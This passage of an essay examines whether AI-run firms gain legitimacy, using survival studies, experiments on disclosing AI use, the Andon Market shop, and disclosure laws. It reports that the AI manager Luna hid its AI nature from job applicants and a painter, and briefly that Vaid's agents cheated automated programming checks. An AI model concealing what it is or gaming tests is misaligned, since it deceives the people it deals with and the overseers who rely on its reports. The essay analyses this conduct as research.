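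Hiding the AI also changes the order in which an AI-run firm gains each kind of legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues summarize a six-stage model of change in highly professionalized fields, in which a new practice gains moral and pragmatic legitimacy in the fourth and fifth stages and cognitive legitimacy only in the sixth. People debate whether the practice is right and useful before they take it for granted. If AI-run bookkeepers pass as ordinary ones, clients will take them for granted before that debate happens.

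### Which judgments require a look inside

Pragmatic legitimacy requires results. A client who receives correct books on time has no practical need to know how the agents produced them, though an explanation would help when the results are hard to check.

Cognitive legitimacy requires only that a firm look familiar. To find a bookkeeping firm comprehensible in this sense, a client needs to know what such a firm is, but not how this one reaches decisions. Its familiar appearance may even discourage people from finding out. The sociologists John Meyer and Richard Scott wrote in 1983 that a completely legitimate organization would be one about which no question could be raised. A human-legible form has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to let people raise questions and get them answered.

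Only moral legitimacy would in principle require that humans be able to understand the firm's inner workings. To answer for the waiters' lost pension contributions, the firm needs a record of why the agent classified the waiters as it did, a person who can understand the record, and the power to change what the agents do next. This requirement has force only if somebody pursues the matter that far, and in the waiters' case the first person to do so would probably be a tax inspector, two years after the mistake.

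## Whether legitimacy helps organizations survive

Legitimacy acts as a selection pressure only if organizations without it fail sooner or find it harder to start. For example, a tax inspector who questions a bookkeeping firm about a two-year-old mistake won't change bookkeeping firms in general unless firms with bad answers then close, or others like them never open. Researchers in organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how organizations are founded and fail, have tested this since the 1980s. They mostly find that organizations with outside approval fail less often, but they have had more trouble showing that the approval is the cause.

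### How researchers test it

A survey of today's organizations would leave out the dead ones. Ecologists therefore try to reconstruct the event history of a whole population, which records when each organization began, what happened to it and when it ended, if it did. They then estimate a hazard model, often in this form:

h(t) = h0(t) · exp(bL + cX)

In this equation, t is an organization's age, and h(t) is its mortality rate, or hazard, at that age. The baseline h0(t) is the rate for an organization whose L and X are both zero. L measures legitimacy, for example 1 for a charity with a registration number and 0 for one without. X stands for other characteristics, such as size. The researchers estimate the weights b and c from the data. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. If b is zero, legitimacy makes no difference. If b is −0.7, exp(b) is about 0.5, so a charity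 with a number dies at about half the rate of an otherwise similar charity of the same age without one.

A charity may take three years to get its number, and charities that close in their first year never get one. Numbered charities would therefore seem to survive longer even if the number did nothing for them. Researchers can avoid this by setting L to 0 until a charity gets its number and to 1 afterwards.

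### Charities, childcare centres and hospitals

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that new organizations are especially likely to die, which he called the liability of newness. Their members are still learning to work together, and outsiders already know other organizations. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared these internal and external explanations using voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change* (Tucker, Singh and Meinhard, 1990) counted 451 such organizations founded there between 1970 and 1982.

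The external explanation fit the data better. A listing in the community directory, a charitable registration number and a larger board at birth each significantly lowered the death rate. Most internal changes had no effect on it, although replacing the chief executive lowered it. This suggests that an organization could change much of its internal structure without much effect on its chances of survival. It doesn't mean that good internal organization is useless, since a change can be for the worse.

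Baum and Oliver (1991), in *Institutional Linkages and Organizational Mortality*, followed childcare organizations in one city from 1971 to 1987. Those with ties to government or community institutions failed less often, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. The benefit also depended on how legitimate the tie itself was.

The size of the effect is clearest in Ruef and Scott (1998), *A Multidimensional Model of Organizational Legitimacy*, which covers 143 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area from 1945 to 1990. Ruef and Scott found that the seven accreditations and memberships they studied fell into two groups. "Technical" legitimacy came mainly from approval to train doctors and from the American College of Surgeons. "Managerial" legitimacy came mainly from the insurer Blue Cross and two hospital associations. Both are close to what Suchman calls moral legitimacy, because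 the approving bodies judged whether the hospitals did things properly.

For technical legitimacy, b was −0.694 per standard deviation, so a hospital one standard deviation above average disappeared at about half the average hospital's rate. For managerial legitimacy, b was −0.475, which makes the rate about 38% lower. These estimates account for the hospital's age, size and ownership, whether it belonged to a chain, and some local conditions. Once Ruef and Scott included legitimacy, the apparent survival advantage of larger hospitals was no longer statistically significant.

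They estimated that top-rated hospitals such as Stanford's had about five times the survival chances of hospitals with average technical legitimacy. This means that their exit rate was about a fifth as high, but exits were rare overall, with 65 in 4,004 hospital-years, or about 1.6% a year. At that rate, 85% of hospitals last ten years, and at a fifth of it, 97% do. The same relative effect would change a population much faster in a trade like restaurants, where closures are common. Only 40 of the 65 exits were dissolutions. Another 10 hospitals were bought by other hospitals, 4 merged as equals, and 11 became something else, such as a nursing home.

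Specialized hospitals, such as those for children or tuberculosis patients, scored 0.77 standard deviations lower on managerial legitimacy than general hospitals. Ruef and Scott suggest that specialized hospitals had difficulty adapting an unusual bureaucracy to standard administrative norms and had few similar hospitals to copy. If the average estimate applies to them, that shortfall alone would raise their exit rate by about 44%. Other firms that don't fit the usual pattern may have the same difficulty. For example, an AI-run firm with no staff could struggle to meet a standard for staff supervision.

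Managerial approval also appeared to matter more in later years. Approval one standard deviation higher went with a 43% lower exit rate before 1966 and a 64% lower rate after 1982, when hospitals relied more on contracts and alliances with organizations they didn't know well. Ruef and Scott had expected this, because a hospital that can't easily check a distant partner's managers can rely on a professional body's opinion of them. But the margins of error are too wide to be confident that the two periods really differed.

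### Franchisors, newspapers and start-ups

Evidence from businesses, which are a closer comparison for most AI-run firms, supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. In *New Firm Survival*, Shane and Foo (1999) studied 1,292 companies that began selling franchises in the United States between 1979 and 1996. A franchisor lets other people run outlets under its brand, so it has to persuade strangers to put money into a business they don't control. Shane and Foo report that legitimacy helped explain which franchisors survived, in addition to economic factors.

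Carroll and Huo's 1986 study of local newspapers, which Singh and Lumsden (1990) review in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, found that customers, competitors, suppliers and regulators affected a newspaper's circulation more than they affected foundings and failures. Political turmoil and similar conditions affected foundings and failures but not circulation. A firm's sales may therefore be a poor guide to the pressures that determine whether it survives. This is only indirect evidence about legitimacy, because turmoil could close one newspaper and lead to the founding of another without changing anyone's opinion of newspapers.

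Most studies of new firms use public registers, so they miss ventures that fail before registering. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, avoided this by using a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who had just begun to organize a business. They found a much higher risk of early failure than previous research had. Ventures were more likely to survive if they gained public recognition as separate organizations, which can come from taking a legal form, dealing with banks and government agencies, or joining a trade association. This held even after they controlled for financial performance.

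There is less research on whether a lack of legitimacy stops organizations from starting, because firms that are never founded leave no record and researchers can only count those that are. In a study that Ruef and Scott cite, Hybels, Ryan and Barley counted favourable and unfavourable articles about biotechnology in the business press from 1971 to 1989. More American biotechnology firms started when the accumulated coverage was more favourable. But journalists may have written favourably about the industry because it was already doing well.

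### When growing numbers make a form familiar

People can also come to accept a whole kind of organization. Only the first few labour unions had to explain what a union was. The sociologist Michael Hannan developed this idea into the theory of density dependence, where density is the number of organizations of a kind. At first, each new organization makes the kind more familiar, so foundings rise and mortality falls. Once the kind is familiar, further additions mostly bring competition, and mortality rises again. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) describes the resulting U-shaped mortality curve, which Hannan and John Freeman found among American unions and others have found in many populations.

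Singh and Lumsden list telephone companies, California wineries and Toronto's voluntary organizations among the exceptions to the early fall in mortality. Carroll and Hannan replied that the records in such studies often begin too late, after the organizational form has become familiar. This explanation is plausible for the Toronto data, which start in 1970, and for the wineries, whose records lack the years just after Prohibition. It is less plausible for the telephone companies, because at least some of those studies had early records.

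Lynne Zucker's more basic objection was that these studies count organizations and infer legitimacy from the count. In a young industry such as semiconductors, mortality might fall because firms are copying each other's technical skills. Mortality might later rise because a form has lost approval, as in the Dutch fur industry, rather than because there are too many competitors. AI-run firms could fail more often for the same reason if their growing numbers brought more scandals.

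*Better Together* (Lander and Heugens, 2017) is a meta-analysis of studies on density, the number of organizations of the same form. Lander and Heugens argue that when the public and the authorities accept a form, density has a stronger effect on founding and a weaker effect on failure. Its effects can also be larger when a field has a clear, typical category. So density probably helps, but how much depends on what people already think of the form and whether they recognize it as distinct.

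The number of companies making disk arrays (a kind of computer storage) grew, but according to Haveman and David this did not establish the disk-array producer as a recognized kind of company. Most of these firms had come from other fields and still took their main identity from them. AI-run firms would be in much the same position if the public knew them as bookkeepers, shops and design studios. Even a thousand AI-run bookkeepers would not make the public more familiar with AI-run organizations if people took them for ordinary bookkeepers.

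### What a gap in mortality does to a population

Suppose a town starts with 100 accepted firms and 100 less accepted ones. Each year 10% of the accepted firms close, compared with 15% of the others. The rates are invented, but the gap is about as large as the difference that one standard deviation of managerial legitimacy made for the Bay Area hospitals. If no firm switches groups and no new ones open, the numbers change as follows.

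| Years | Accepted firms left | Less accepted firms left | Accepted firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 51% |
| 5 | 59 | 44 | 57% |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 76% |

The ten-year figures, 35% and 20%, are 0.90 and 0.85 raised to the tenth power. By then an even mix has become about 64 to 36, although a resident would hardly have noticed the difference in any single year.

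Founding more of the less accepted firms can cancel this out. If people started about 1.8 times as many less accepted firms as accepted ones, the two kinds would be equally common after ten years, because 20% of 180 is roughly 35% of 100. A smaller difference is enough if new firms keep opening at a steady rate. If equal numbers of each kind open every year, the mix eventually settles at 60% accepted and 40% less accepted, so opening 1.5 times as many of the less accepted kind would restore an even split.

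Firms run by AI should be cheap to start, so a ratio of 1.8 is not far-fetched. A bank that closes the accounts of badly run firms a little sooner than those of other firms might have almost no effect on how common badly run firms are. Turning firms away before they open changes the mix much faster. If gatekeepers turned away 44 of every 100 less accepted firms at that stage and treated all firms equally afterwards, there would be 64 more accepted firms for every 36 less accepted ones on the first day.

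### Whether the approval causes the survival

The most obvious alternative explanation is that better organizations attract more approval. A careful treasurer will send in a charity's registration form and will probably also keep the charity solvent. The charity would then have outlived its neighbours even without a registration number, and b would include the treasurer's effect on survival. Researchers can include size and age in X, but they rarely have a measure of how careful the treasurer was.

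Research on franchisors shows how hard it is to separate the effect of legitimacy from other causes of survival. According to franchise.co.nz's *What Successful Franchisors Have In Common*, the more successful new franchisors were more likely to register with state authorities and join the industry association. They were also larger, had better-known brands and employed fewer head-office staff per outlet, and many of these traits are related. Shane (2001) studied 170 new franchise contracts in *Entrepreneurs, Contracts, and the Failure of Young Firms* and found that chains that gave each franchisee an exclusive territory were more likely to survive. Shane argues that selection favours efficient contracts, an explanation that does not involve approval.

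Approval may also fall because an organization is already failing. Accreditation takes time and money, so a hospital that expects to close has little reason to maintain it. Ruef and Scott acknowledge that organizations choose which approvals to pursue, partly based on what they expect to gain.

Yang and Aldrich's result helps somewhat here, since recognition still mattered among ventures with similar finances. But a determined founder may both join the trade association and work weekends, and the accounts would not show that determination. None of these studies assigned approvals at random, which would be the cleanest test. Approval probably helps organizations survive to some extent, because a charity or hospital can't get certain kinds of money without it, but its effect could be well below the estimated coefficients.

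A Canadian charity with a registration number can give donors receipts that lower their taxes, so the number would bring in donations even if nobody thought better of the charity for having it. Childcare centres' ties to public institutions could likewise bring resources as well as respect. The hazard model's estimate of the effect of L includes both. Whether the benefit comes from resources or respect hardly matters to a firm that only wants to stay open, but it matters for predicting what would happen elsewhere. A certificate that carries no money or legal right may improve an AI-run design studio's chances of survival much less than a registration number improved a Toronto charity's.

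The strongest results come largely from organizations in this position. The Toronto organizations were voluntary, and for-profit hospitals make up less than a fifth of the observations in the hospital study. After the American government introduced Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, federal spending on health services in the Bay Area soon exceeded county spending by three to one. Officials had to justify funding one hospital over another and could not easily compare the hospitals' results, so they relied on professional approval. A café choosing a bookkeeper does not have to justify its choice. Ruef and Scott warn that few organizations are evaluated as strictly as hospitals. Heugens and Lander found that the average link between conformity and performance varied widely between settings, and the same is probably true of survival.

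For AI-run firms, what the measures of legitimacy record matters at least as much as whether legitimacy causes survival. A directory listing shows only that an organization was listed. Hospital accreditation is much more demanding, but Ruef and Scott note that even there, superficial checks of structure and procedure were far more common than checks of patient outcomes. These studies can therefore show that organizations with the approved form last longer, but not that selection favours organizations that people can understand and correct, because nobody measured those qualities.

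Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory suggests that legitimacy might help organizations survive. They argued that modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account rationally for what they do, and that this requires a structure that stays much the same from day to day. Haveman and David report that changes to an organization's core features generally raise its risk of failure. Software can repeat a procedure exactly, which should help an AI-run firm look reliable. But an update to its AI model could change how the whole firm behaves overnight, while its registration, address and certificates stay the same.

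How much a firm gains by faking legitimacy depends on why approved organizations survive more often. If approval only marks organizations that are already sound, a badly run firm that obtains it by deception will fail anyway, but if approval itself brings clients and money, the same firm may survive because of it. The more legitimacy itself improves survival, as the hazard models suggest, the more a firm gains by obtaining the certificate without the conduct it certifies.

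Even if a lack of legitimacy does make organizations more likely to fail, their failure might not remove the conduct that gatekeepers object to. When a hospital closes, its staff scatter and the building goes to someone else, so little of the old organization remains. But if the owner of a failed AI-run bookkeeping firm restarted it under a new name, an organizational ecologist would record one death and one founding, while clients would get the same bookkeeping.

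## How customers and trading partners respond to AI-run businesses

A firm with every registration in order can still fail if too few people will buy from it, supply it or work for it. If people avoid a business once they learn that AI agents run it, that adds to the pressure from banks and licensing offices. Estimates of how strongly people react vary widely. In a 2019 experiment, a chatbot made about a fifth as many sales when it introduced itself as a chatbot as when it didn't. In a 2026 trial, online shops earned more per visitor when they offered a sales agent that called itself an AI.

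Most of these experiments tested an AI tool or an AI-written message inside a human-run organization, so they are only indirect evidence about a firm that no human manages.

### Early experiments

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model's earlier forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even though it made smaller errors than the human forecasters. They seemed to lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. An AI-run bookkeeping firm might therefore lose a client over a misplaced receipt that the client would forgive if a human had misplaced it.

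Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in 2019. When estimating something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, people relied more on the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants had not first seen the algorithm fail, which may explain part of the difference. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) concludes from the two studies that trust in algorithms depends on the context.

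In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues measured actual purchases when a financial company phoned customers about renewing a loan. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that a chatbot that did not say it was a bot sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

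That figure is probably close to the worst case, because the bots of 2019 were far less capable than today's and an unexpected sales call is easy to end.

### What disclosure does to trust

The main recent evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which consistently found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The study included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann also report that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

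In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann connect the loss of trust to Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller or larger, although a replication found the same pattern.

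Participants who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann match these ratings to cognitive, pragmatic and moral legitimacy. They suggest that the unusual practice makes people look more closely and then doubt the director's effort and sincerity. The experiment cannot confirm that order, because it measured all three ratings without varying any of them separately. People also expect personal attention in a dismissal, and they might care much less about who drafted an invoice.

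Schilke and Reimann also asked 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 of them had no concerns. The other 76 complained that this wasn't common practice or that the manager was taking the easy route, and at least one asked for clarity about who was accountable.

If Schilke and Reimann are right about the order, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, because nothing will prompt people to look closely. This would help an honest AI-run firm, but people could still have the same moral objections and never raise them.

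People can also suspect AI when nobody has disclosed using it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI-written content mainly when they know it is mixed with human-written work. Any book on Amazon without verifiable origins can then attract suspicion. If AI-run bookkeepers hid that AI ran them, human bookkeepers who work by email could also lose customers' trust.

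A low price may not overcome such doubts. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) compared human and robot sellers who offered small or large discounts. People suspected more hidden drawbacks when an autonomous agent's offer was unreasonably generous, and the more drawbacks they suspected, the less they trusted the seller. When the analysis controlled for this suspicion, whether the seller was a robot made no significant difference. An AI-run bookkeeper that charges a tenth of the usual fee might do better to explain how it can charge so little.

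### What people do when they buy

UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a 2025 Edelman survey in which only 32% of Americans said they trust AI. Shoppers' behaviour suggests much less resistance to AI. Tannenbaum describes a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which a chatbot answering shoppers' questions on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% compared with no such service. Returns and ratings got no worse.

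Tannenbaum's own trial, which is much larger, ran from May to September 2026 on 100 websites and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of each site. Some visitors saw no sales agent. Others could chat with Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, which appeared with the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). On 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with Javo later bought or booked, compared with 11.20% for the staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with the staff.

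Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, so it had an interest in the result. The design also leaves the effect of disclosure on revenue unknown, because every visitor who could chat with an AI saw the label. Revenue might have risen more without it. The comparison with human staff covers only people who engaged with the chat, so it would miss anyone the label put off.

The difference from Luo's experiment is still large, probably partly because of the setting. The website's visitors had chosen to be there and could ignore the chat, whereas the loan customers had to deal with the bot or hang up. The visitors were also buying from a shop that people ran, and they may be happy to ask an AI about sofas as long as they expect a person to help if the one they buy is broken.

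An obvious commercial motive may bring back some of the resistance, and an AI-run shop has a commercial motive in everything it recommends. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites a 2026 finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for products an AI recommends than for products a human recommends.

Business buyers may behave differently from consumers, because a company that relies on a supplier for months has more to lose than someone buying a sofa. Tannenbaum's trial included only three business logistics sites, too few to tell.

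### Andon Market

Customers, suppliers and workers at Andon Market deal with a business that an AI agent manages. Andon Labs, the company behind Project Vend's shop, opened the store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the models Anthropic has released since.

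Stan's report and NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* describe roughly this division of work.

| Task | What Luna does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Chooses the goods, sets prices, haggles with suppliers and places orders | Approve significant purchases, unpack and restock |
| Premises | Sets the opening hours, designed the logo, arranged internet and rubbish collection | Signed the three-year lease, opened the bank account, installed the router |
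| Staff | Writes job advertisements, interviews, chooses whom to hire, sets schedules | Formally employ the staff and carry out dismissals |
| Sales | Takes orders by phone and creates the transaction on an iPad | Greet customers and help them with the checkout |

People therefore dealt with the landlord and the bank, the two parties most likely to ask who was in charge. Luna relied less on people when dealing with suppliers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, says Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed terms with artists without prior human approval. It also mentions vendors who stopped replying, a problem human shopkeepers have too.

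Customers knew about the AI if they read the chalkboard outside, which announced the "First AI run store!!!" Some came because of it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a resident who tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie. The shop's first customer bargained successfully, getting a sweatshirt worth around $70 after he mentioned a possible YouTube video, though he told NBC News he wished the experiment were unnecessary. A woman who runs a clinic across the street bought granola bars and found the voice on the phone "too AI-y". All three were willing to deal with Luna, but reporters inside the shop would not have met people who disliked the idea enough to stay away.

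Job applicants got no such notice. Luna interviewed about 20 people with its camera off and told them it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that mentioning the AI in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna's business advertised the AI to customers because it attracted them, but Luna avoided mentioning it to applicants, without being instructed to treat the two groups differently.

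The painter whom Luna hired for the shop's mural also did not know at first that Luna was an AI. The painter told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted the AI, but finished the job anyway. Melissa Ayr, a local artist, knew Luna was an AI when she negotiated with it over which of her works the shop would display. Her husband, who works in AI, thought the process showed where the industry was heading. These are only two suppliers, but the painter's case shows that someone can object to an AI-run business and still work for it.

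The staff seem to have found Luna odd more than oppressive. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs asked it to look up an attendance policy it had written months earlier and lost track of. Andon Labs employs all the staff on guaranteed pay, so their acceptance of Luna may largely reflect their trust in a human employer. Willison (2026) reports that baristas at Andon Labs' AI-run café in Stockholm responded to strange purchases by setting up a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". The AI manager had ordered 120 eggs, for example, although the café had no stove.

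Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The reporter had to phone Luna to buy a can of Olipop soda, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

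The losses don't show that customers are averse to AI, because the shop sells board games, candles and books that few people need, and its checkout is slower than a human cashier. A shop with the same stock and a human manager might also be empty. Quinn described the shop as still under Luna's management in November, but the store's lead employee told Axios that its backers would cover rent and operations for three years, so its survival doesn't show that customers accept it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

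An AI manager will probably not attract customers for long. Luna's post acknowledged that novelty brings people in once, and that the shop itself has to give them a reason to return. Once AI-run shops are common, a new one won't get a visit from NBC News, so its owner will have less reason to put up a sign saying that an AI runs it.

### Why a penalty for disclosure rewards concealment

When customers penalize disclosure, a firm that tells them about its AI loses sales it would have kept by staying quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosure costs a bookkeeping firm 10% of its sales and later exposure would cost it 40%, including any fine. The firm can then expect to lose less by concealing its AI as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%, because a quarter of 40 is 10. If the owner can close the firm and reopen under another name, exposure might cost only 15%, which would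 raise that threshold to about 67%.

Schilke and Reimann found that having one's AI use exposed reduces trust more than disclosing it does. This is a weaker argument for honesty than it may seem, especially for a bookkeeping firm that deals with its clients only by email.

Because customers dislike AI, firms that disclose using it would sell less and close sooner. Over time, customers would be left with more concealed AI and less disclosed AI. Schilke and Reimann warn of a similar effect from mandatory disclosure, which puts those who comply at a disadvantage unless it is strongly enforced.

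### What disclosure laws require

California's bot law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to deceive people in the state into a purchase or sale by misleading them about whether it is a bot. A business avoids liability by clearly disclosing the bot. The law applies only where there is an intent to deceive, so it does not require businesses to disclose every chatbot. It covers only commercial transactions and elections, so Luna's job interviews appear to fall outside it.

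A broader rule in the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The rule protects anyone the system talks to, including a job applicant or a supplier's sales clerk.

Both laws cover the conversation but not who manages the business. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a café with an ordinary awning, tables and menu, and nothing visible from the pavement to show that an AI makes the decisions. A customer who orders from the human barista never interacts with the AI, so the EU rule alone does not entitle them to know about it. An AI-run bookkeeping firm could similarly hire one person to answer the phone and leave everything else to AI agents. Delaware's draft bill on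 AI-managed companies addresses this gap more directly by proposing a notice to the people and firms such companies deal with.

The penalties may also be too small to make a small firm disclose. For small and medium-sized companies, the EU's maximum fine for breaking its disclosure rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A bookkeeping firm that built its own agents and takes in €200,000 a year could owe at most €6,000. If disclosure would cost it 10% of its sales, or €20,000 a year, the fine alone would not make disclosure worthwhile, even if the firm were certain to be caught. The firm would also have to expect exposure to drive away enough clients to make up the difference.

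### When the buyer is an AI agent

An AI agent that buys supplies for a café would probably compare prices, delivery times and terms, which favours AI-run firms if they are cheaper. It also has no reason to find a seller's voice unsettling. But it would follow its owner's instructions, and an owner could tell it to buy only from firms with a named person who handles complaints. People rarely check this for a small purchase, whereas an agent could search the company register before every order. AI buyers could therefore make sellers lose money over a preference that people mostly state without acting on.

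However, they could apply it only to what they can verify. A register can show that a firm has a director, but not that the director reads the ledgers. An AI-run seller could also learn which statements satisfy buying agents and put them on every page of its website. Research in which AI judges favoured AI-written material suggests that this might work well.

AI buyers may not all want the same thing. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark that tested AI sellers on two simulated customers. The sellers' scores with the two customers correlated at only 0.24, so a seller that did well with one often did not do well with the other. Both simulators imitate human shoppers, and agents that buy for a business could behave differently. But if many cafés used the same buying agent, its developer could exclude or readmit a whole class of AI-run suppliers at all of those cafés with one update.

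## When competition outweighs the pressure to conform

An AI-run supplier that loses most of its customers can still do well if its costs are low enough that it can profit from the rest. Whether a firm fails for lack of acceptance therefore depends partly on how much it gains by operating without it.

### Where results count and where form counts

In 1983, the sociologists Richard Scott and John Meyer distinguished between technical environments, where the market rewards organizations for working effectively and efficiently, and institutional environments, where organizations have to follow elaborate rules to get support and legitimacy. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) quotes their definitions. A screw factory operates mostly in a technical environment because buyers can measure its screws, while a school operates mostly in an institutional one because its results are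 much harder to measure.

Scott (1990), in *Changes in Organizations and in Organizational Research*, treats competition and the pressure to conform as two scales, and an organization can be high or low on each. Banks and general hospitals are high on both, since they must produce results and also follow procedure. Most manufacturers face stronger pressure over output, while schools, churches and law firms face stronger pressure over procedure. Health clubs and American childcare providers are low on both, and Scott observed that such organizations tend to be small and unstable. He thought a kind of organization needs at least one of the two pressures to last, because each also brings support.

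The two environments also place different demands on firms, with one requiring predictable results and the other requiring an account of past actions that outsiders can understand and accept. The second demand comes close to requiring an organizational form that humans can understand, so AI-run firms would probably face it much more in some trades than in others.

| Business | How well buyers can judge the work | How far rules prescribe who does it and how | Pressure likely to dominate |
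|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fairly well, though security flaws can stay hidden | Little, for ordinary programs | Results |
| Trading with the owner's money | Very well, from daily gains and losses | Somewhat, through brokers and exchanges | Results |
| Retail | Well for price and delivery, less well for safety | Somewhat, and more for food or medicines | Results |
| Care of old people | Poorly, because residents may be unable to complain | Heavily in many countries | Form |
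| Law | Poorly, because a good lawyer can lose a case | Heavily, usually with a licence | Form |

A trader who starts to manage other people's money moves up the second scale at once, because most countries require a licence for that.

Competition on results rewards whatever passes the buyer's check, so even work that is easy to judge can be misjudged if the check is bad. Software seems to be the clearest case of such competition, yet Vaid's agents cheated on programming problems that were graded by an automatic check. A buyer's check may be no more thorough than a school inspector's glance at the timetable.

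### Colleges that taught accounting

The best-known evidence that organizations can break with accepted forms and prosper comes from American higher education. *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. Many added professional and vocational programmes, although institutional theory predicted that they would keep to traditional subjects like history and philosophy.

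Changes in what students wanted, along with local economic and demographic conditions, strongly predicted which colleges broke with tradition. The colleges grew less alike over the period and generally did not copy the most prestigious among them. Breaking with tradition did not harm enrolment or survival and often helped.

Colleges that expected to gain from vocational courses were presumably the most likely to add them, so the result doesn't show that every college would have gained. The colleges that added them went against their field's ideals but pleased the students who paid the fees. In Suchman's terms, they traded some moral legitimacy for pragmatic legitimacy. They also remained recognizable as colleges, so their change was much smaller than running a college with no human staff would be.

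A college can add an accounting course on its own authority, but some departures from convention require other institutions to agree, however much students might like them. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, gives the example of a college that wants to replace grades with written comments. It can do so only if graduate and professional schools agree to admit students without grades.

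### The fall of the conglomerate

Established forms can also lose their protection. By the 1970s, the conglomerate, a company that owns businesses in unrelated industries, was a normal way to organize a large American corporation. In the 1980s, buyers found they could make money by taking conglomerates over and selling the parts. Jerry Davis, Kristina Diekmann and Catherine Tinsley followed the largest American industrial companies through that decade in *The Decline and Fall of the Conglomerate Firm in the 1980s* (1994). They found that more diversified companies were more likely to become takeover targets, and argued that business people had stopped believing in the conglomerate form itself.

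*Industrial De-Diversification and its Consequences for Productivity* reports that in the second half of the decade, the average number of industries in which a firm operated fell by 14%, and the share of firms in a single industry rose by 54%. Selection and adaptation both contributed. New firms were much less diversified than those that disappeared, and the firms that continued also left some of their industries. *The Rise and Fall of the Conglomerates* (Fridson, 2026) reports that by the start of 2026, only 3M and Honeywell still counted as industrial conglomerates in the S&P 500, and Honeywell was splitting into three companies.

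Efficiency explains at least part of this. Among parent firms with the same number of plants, those operating in more industries had less productive plants. But some companies may have diversified because they were already struggling in a declining trade, and a change of fashion among investors could have lowered conglomerates' share prices regardless of their productivity. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the power of competition than the colleges are. It does show how quickly an accepted form can disappear once outsiders can profit from dismantling it. Someone who thinks AI agents could run a chain of bookkeeping offices at half the cost could likewise buy the chain, keep its name and licences, and dismiss the staff.

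### How large a penalty a cheap firm can bear

Suppose a human-run firm and an AI-run firm would sell equal amounts at the same price, p, if everyone accepted both. Each sale costs the human-run firm cH and the AI-run firm cA. Lack of acceptance costs the AI-run firm a share of its sales, d. It still makes more profit than its rival if

(1 − d)(p − cA) > p − cH

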